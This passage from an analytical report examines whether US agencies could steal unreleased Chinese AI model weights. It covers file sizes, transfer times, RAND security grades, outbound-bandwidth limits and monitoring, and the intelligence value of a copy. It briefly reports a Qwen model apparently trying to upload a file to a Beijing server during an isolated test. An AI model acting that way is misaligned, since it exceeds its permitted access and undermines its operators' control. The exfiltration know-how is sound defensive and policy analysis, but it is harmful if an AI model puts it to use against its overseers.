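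Computing power is another limit. In May the intelligence agencies had too few modern Nvidia chips on their classified networks to run the newest versions of ChatGPT, although Mythos could run on older ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to fix this. Congress still had to pass it, and the White House was moving $800 million from other programmes in the meantime. Even with the money, building the data centres would take a long time.

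The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government new models with strong hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The programme is for testing, and Kosiba did not say whether it had started.

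### China without Mythos

China was not among the countries that got Mythos. Many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run the same software in which the model found flaws, according to a New York Times passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Shen's *Mutually assured disruption* (2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, called the model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave to the United States alone.

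Qihoo 360 announced its own version of Mythos in June 2026. *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported Zhou's claim that 360's version had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The others may be false alarms, or officials may not have checked them yet. Zhou also admitted that it was 20–30% less capable than American models, but did not explain how anyone had measured this. Shah mentions "suggestions" that China built something like Mythos years ago, but gives no source for them. Zhou's admission is more believable than these suggestions, although he was selling a product and had an interest in making the American threat sound serious.

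The American advantage may not last long. Officials in Washington think China could be about six months behind in developing the most powerful models, according to *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the Times report. Chinese companies have also gained access to other restricted American models through resellers, and several developers now have models with abilities similar to Mythos's.

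AI that finds software flaws also helps defenders. When Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in Linux, a developer in Beijing can install the same update. But the partners have little reason to examine Chinese email systems or office programs, which the NSA could search with the best American models while their Chinese makers relied on weaker ones. Replacing foreign software may therefore have made some Chinese companies easier to attack, at least for now. Updates also help only those who install them, and the break-ins through Ray showed that some Chinese AI research organisations had not done so.

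### The balance for an AI company

A Chinese ministry is probably harder to break into than it was in 2010, because it has replaced much of its American equipment and the country's best investigators watch its networks. An AI developer has gained less from these changes. It still depends on foreign software and often on American chips, and it may train its models in another country. It may also have grown faster than its security team, as DeepSeek's exposed database suggests. AI has also made it easier for attackers to find ways into a network.

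Breaking into such a company is therefore probably no harder for the NSA today than breaking into Huawei was, and may well be easier. Staying undetected for years is harder, because someone is now more likely to be looking for intruders.

This judgement depends on how well the leading Chinese developers protect themselves, which they don't publish. It is also unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos or any other model against one of them, or how many experienced operators the agency still has. The Chinese government may be giving a few of these companies the kind of protection it gives its own ministries, and would have little reason to announce it.

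## From access to a network to a copy of the weights

An agency that had broken into a Chinese AI company might have no reason to steal its model, because the company might be about to publish the weights. Most of China's leading models seem to stay secret only briefly, and their files are so large that copying them could take until the developer releases them.

### Which Chinese weights are secret

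China's strongest open-weight model in late 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI put its weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes the model as the largest open model in the world.

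Alibaba's newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights, Stan (2026) reported on 16 November in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Customers can use the model on Alibaba's servers but can't download it. ByteDance has long kept its main Doubao models closed too.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Public |
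| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Secret |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | About 1 trillion | Public |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 753 billion | Public |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | About 500 billion | Public |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 428 billion | Public |

The sizes of GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of open models. The sizes of MiMo and DeepSeek come from *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial exams.

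Moonshot releases a model's weights soon after announcing it. It announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. A thief who obtained either model's weights on launch day would have had them less than two weeks before everyone else.

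The weights also exist for some time before the launch, while the company finishes and tests the model. Developers rarely disclose how long that takes. K3.1 Pro probably wasn't secret for much more than three months, because Moonshot made it by training K3 further. For most of that time, the NSA could download K3 and get a good idea of what K3.1 Pro would be like.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still withhold the training data, the training code, records of failed experiments and any models it never meant to release. In addition to K3's weights, Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of the training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

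Alibaba seems to be moving away from openness. In July it previewed Qwen3.8 and promised to publish the weights soon, but *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) noted that it had not yet released weights or test results. In August it was planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight model, according to *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (TechNode, 2026). Three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed. State media still praise open models as a national achievement, so the government may not want other developers to follow. If they do, there will be more Chinese models whose weights US agencies can examine only by stealing them.

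### What a complete copy requires

To run a stolen model, a thief must gain access to the machines that hold its weights, copy every file, and have suitable software and computers.

Before a launch, a careful developer can keep a model's finished weights in one data centre. Once it sells access, it has to load a complete copy onto every group of servers that answers customers. Qwen4-Max must therefore exist in many more places now than it did before 11 November, when Alibaba opened a limited preview. A developer that trains abroad also has at least one copy outside China.

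Developers also create extra copies of the weights through carelessness. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although they increasingly keep them only in data centres. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding an extra copy with weaker protection. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number was in the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unrealistic.

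The thief also needs every file. K3 uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token, or piece of text, passes through only a small part of the model. It uses 16 of its 896 "experts" at a time, and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (less than 4%) for each token. A thief can't take just that part, because the next token may use different experts. Every token also passes through all 93 layers, so a gap in any one layer could spoil every answer.

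According to RAND, someone with stolen weights would also need enough computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, to use them. The architecture takes up far less space than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. For K3, Moonshot recommends specialised software and a "supernode", a large group of closely linked chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

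The United States has plenty of such computers, but the NSA would presumably want to run a stolen model on its classified networks, which have been short of modern chips. It could probably find enough chips for one important Chinese model, but running the model would take computing power away from other work.

### How long a copy would take to move

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), or 8 trillion bits. At a steady 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, transferring it would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 10 megabits a second it would take about nine days, and at one megabit about three months.

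K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters, but Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format. According to iGeeksBlog, the official files total about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter. Alibaba hasn't published the size of Qwen4-Max, so the table gives two possibilities.

| Model | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
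| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 14 days | Nearly 5 months |
| Qwen4-Max, if compressed as much as K3 | About 1.3 TB | 30 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| Qwen4-Max, at two bytes per parameter | 4.8 TB | 4 days | 6 weeks | Nearly 15 months |

At the middle speed, a thief who started copying K3 on the day of the announcement would have had about 70% of the files when Moonshot published the weights ten days later. At one megabit a second, the transfer would not have finished before Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro.

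An agency that wanted an open-weight model before its release would therefore need to have access already. A team that moved as slowly as the intruders at the National Time Service Center reportedly did would have to target the model the company would build the following year.

These files are far larger than anything Chinese investigators have reported stolen from a single company. CNCERT says intruders took 4.98 gigabytes from the materials institute and 1.03 gigabytes from the energy company's code server. One terabyte is about 200 times the first amount and about 970 times the second. K3 is about 310 times the first and about 1,500 times the second. CNCERT says the intruders took the 1.03 gigabytes in a single day. At that rate, copying K3 would have taken more than four years.

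The comparison is only suggestive. CNCERT could report only what it detected, so its figures would not include a terabyte moved unnoticed. The intruders at both organisations were also looking for documents, so the totals reflect what they wanted and are weak evidence of how much they could have moved. The deliberately small transfers from the energy company's fullest mailboxes are better evidence that size is an obstacle, as is the concern about large transfers that the NSA expressed in its 2013 budget.

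Size is also much less of an obstacle to carrying the weights out by hand than to sending them over a network. The 80 terabytes of storage that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia in their suitcases would have held about 50 copies of K3. An employee allowed to copy the weights onto a drive could carry them out in a coat pocket, so a well-run company would not give any single employee that permission.

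### RAND's grades of attack and defence

RAND's 2024 report also grades attackers and defences on a scale from one to five. Each defence grade describes what a developer would need to stop attackers of the same grade. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies.

| Grade | Attacker | Examples of what RAND thought would be needed |
|---|---|---|
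| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all access |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
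| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | A network cut off from the outside world, eight layers |

Grade 4 includes operations that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 times a year. Grade 5 covers only the few operations they care about most. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 security was "currently not possible". It did not think ordinary commercial products could protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state.

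*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation at the top of the scale, grade 5, as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard is meant to let AI developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include Rob Joyce, who used to run TAO, so at least one contributor knew the problem from the attacker's side. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still ranks protecting weights from the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

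Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep the weights in sealed-off enclaves with a physical limit on how much data can leave, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defence fails. RAND's experts had disagreed about such limits: some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

Whether a limit on outgoing data is practical seems to depend on what the developer does with the model. At 0.4 megabits a second, a thief would need about a year to copy K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's speed as 32.9 tokens a second. At about four bytes a token, one user's answers take up roughly a thousandth of a megabit a second, so the same limit would support fewer than 400 users at a time. That might be enough for a research team. To serve 100,000 users at once, the company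 would have to allow more than 100 megabits a second, and at that speed a thief could copy K3 in about a day and a half.

A model on sale to the public is therefore harder to protect in this way than one that only staff use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks for this situation, with the aim of making a covert copy take days or even years rather than minutes or hours. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and sets out a design for purpose-built level 5 data centres with one-way data links. According to the report, such buildings would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which a company competing for customers would find hard to accept.

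### An American attacker and a Chinese defender

RAND's scale applies equally well to American operations against foreign AI developers, though most writing about it concerns foreign spies targeting American ones. RAND used the 231 American cyber operations of 2011 as evidence of what states can do. The NSA and Cyber Command clearly belong in the top group.

If RAND is right, a top-priority American operation would have a good chance of stealing weights from any AI developer in the world, including every Chinese one. Nobody has shown that a Chinese company has reached level 5, and the American effort to reach it is still at the draft stage. An ordinary NSA operation would also have a fair chance against a developer below level 4. We don't know the level of any Chinese developer. DeepSeek's open database in January 2025 was a level 1 failure, but it is weak evidence of how the company guards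 its weights.

The scale is limited as evidence because it describes the defences that experts think would stop each kind of attacker and doesn't measure how often attackers succeed. The experts disagreed most about the top grades. Some told RAND that level 3 would be enough against anybody, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder a grade 5 operation.

Whether the United States obtains a copy of a Chinese model depends as much on its priorities as on its skill. If it can mount only a handful of grade 5 operations, it has to weigh targeting a Chinese AI company against targeting China's army, nuclear forces or Communist Party leadership. The president's June 2026 order to collect intelligence on foreign AI makes an AI company a more likely target than before, but intelligence agencies could also satisfy the order with much less than a copy of a model.

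China has some advantages as a defender. RAND's 38 routes to the weights include bribing staff, placing a spy among job applicants and breaking into buildings, all of which are more dangerous for American agents in Hangzhou than hacking from Maryland. RAND also thought private companies would probably need their own government's help to reach level 5. A Chinese developer can get that help if Beijing decides its model is important enough, and may have little choice about accepting it.

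The supply chain favours the United States. At level 5, a developer should use only hardware and software that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Chinese developers who depend on American chips and foreign software can't meet that condition.

RAND also warns that developers will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against companies on their own soil. In China that threat comes from the Chinese government, but it could indirectly help the NSA. If a Chinese agency or the army demanded its own copy of a secret model, the NSA would have another place to look for it, though perhaps a better-guarded one.

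The United States could therefore plausibly steal unreleased Chinese weights if Washington made it a high priority, but would be rather less likely to succeed if it were a routine task. The scale doesn't allow a more exact estimate.

### What a copy would be worth

*AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who stole a leading model could wipe out years of technological advantage, which is true for a country that is behind. The United States has the best models, and American officials estimate that China is perhaps six months behind, so stealing a Chinese model would seldom give the United States an ability it didn't already have.

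Chinese models are close enough to American ones to matter. Xinhua reported in July that K3 came third, behind two American models, in the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On one test of office work, it came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A copy of such a model would be useful mainly as intelligence about what China can do.

The simplest use of stolen weights would be to test a model before its release. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it lawfully and cheaply. Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost about $2,400 to run on K3, and Alibaba charges less for Qwen4-Max than Moonshot does for K3. Developers' own figures don't agree, but independent tests can settle the question without stolen weights. On a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% in Moonshot's results and 59.6% in Alibaba's.

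Stolen weights would let an agency run tests that it can't run as a customer. It could test the model before launch and without revealing its questions to Alibaba, which matters if they are classified questions about nuclear weapons or American computer networks. It could also remove the safety training to see what the model would do for someone else who had removed it. Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's skill at cyberattacks. That is hard to check by only sending the model questions, but someone with the weights could train the model further and see how quickly the skill appeared.

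A copy of a model's weights could also warn policymakers about the model before its release. They were unprepared when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. An agency that had R1's weights in December could have warned them, but so could an agency that had an email containing R1's test results. The email would have been quicker to steal and much easier to explain to policymakers.

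The third use would be to look for hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code for certain users or sending data back to the developer. In October, according to Stan, the Canadian company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. The incident gives some reason for concern, but it doesn't by itself show whether Alibaba intended the attempt.

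Cohere found this in a model that anyone can download. Such hidden behaviour is most dangerous in open models, because companies around the world install them on their own computers, but US agencies can study these models without breaking into a network. A closed model such as Qwen4-Max runs on Alibaba's servers, where Alibaba receives the user's data anyway. Stealing the weights would help most with a model that the Chinese army or government used privately, because US agencies would have no lawful copy to test.

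A stolen copy also loses value quickly. Moonshot replaced K3 after about three months, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max four months after previewing Qwen3.8. To stay informed, an agency would have to steal a new model several times a year, risking discovery each time.

### Cheaper targets

Much of what the US government wants to know about a Chinese developer, such as its chip supply and what the Chinese government has asked of it, is in the developer's emails, chat messages and plans. The weights contain none of this, although a specialist could infer some of the training methods from them.

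Such material is also easier to take. A ten-page research plan of perhaps one megabyte would take eight seconds to move at the slowest speed in the table. Many employees need access to this material, and it sits on office computers connected to the internet. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how the company designed its AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. NightEagle reportedly stole email.

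Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale from weights to know-how, meaning the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. They found know-how harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An eavesdropper might learn an important technique from one phone call. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of getting such secrets from employees, who may accidentally reveal them at a conference.

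Know-how can also be worth more than a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give the thief a model to use immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. They add that a technique is worth most to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That describes the leading American companies better than anyone else. Moonshot says that better design and training raised its computing efficiency by 250% on limited hardware. An American company with far more chips could gain more from such an improvement than Moonshot did.

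Chinese developers publish many of their best techniques, as Moonshot did in its report on K3, so a thief might obtain little that they weren't about to publish anyway. The US rule on commercial espionage would also discourage the NSA from passing unpublished techniques to an American company. The government could still use what it learned to judge how fast China was likely to advance, which the June order calls for.

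If an agency were secretly reading a developer's email, stealing the weights could also put that easier source at risk. A transfer of more than a terabyte might alert the company's investigators, who would then search the whole network and cut off the agency's access to the email as well. For an open-weight model, the agency would be taking that risk to get the weights only a few weeks early. The risk would be easier to justify for a closed model built for the Chinese army, or for one that had overtaken the best American systems.
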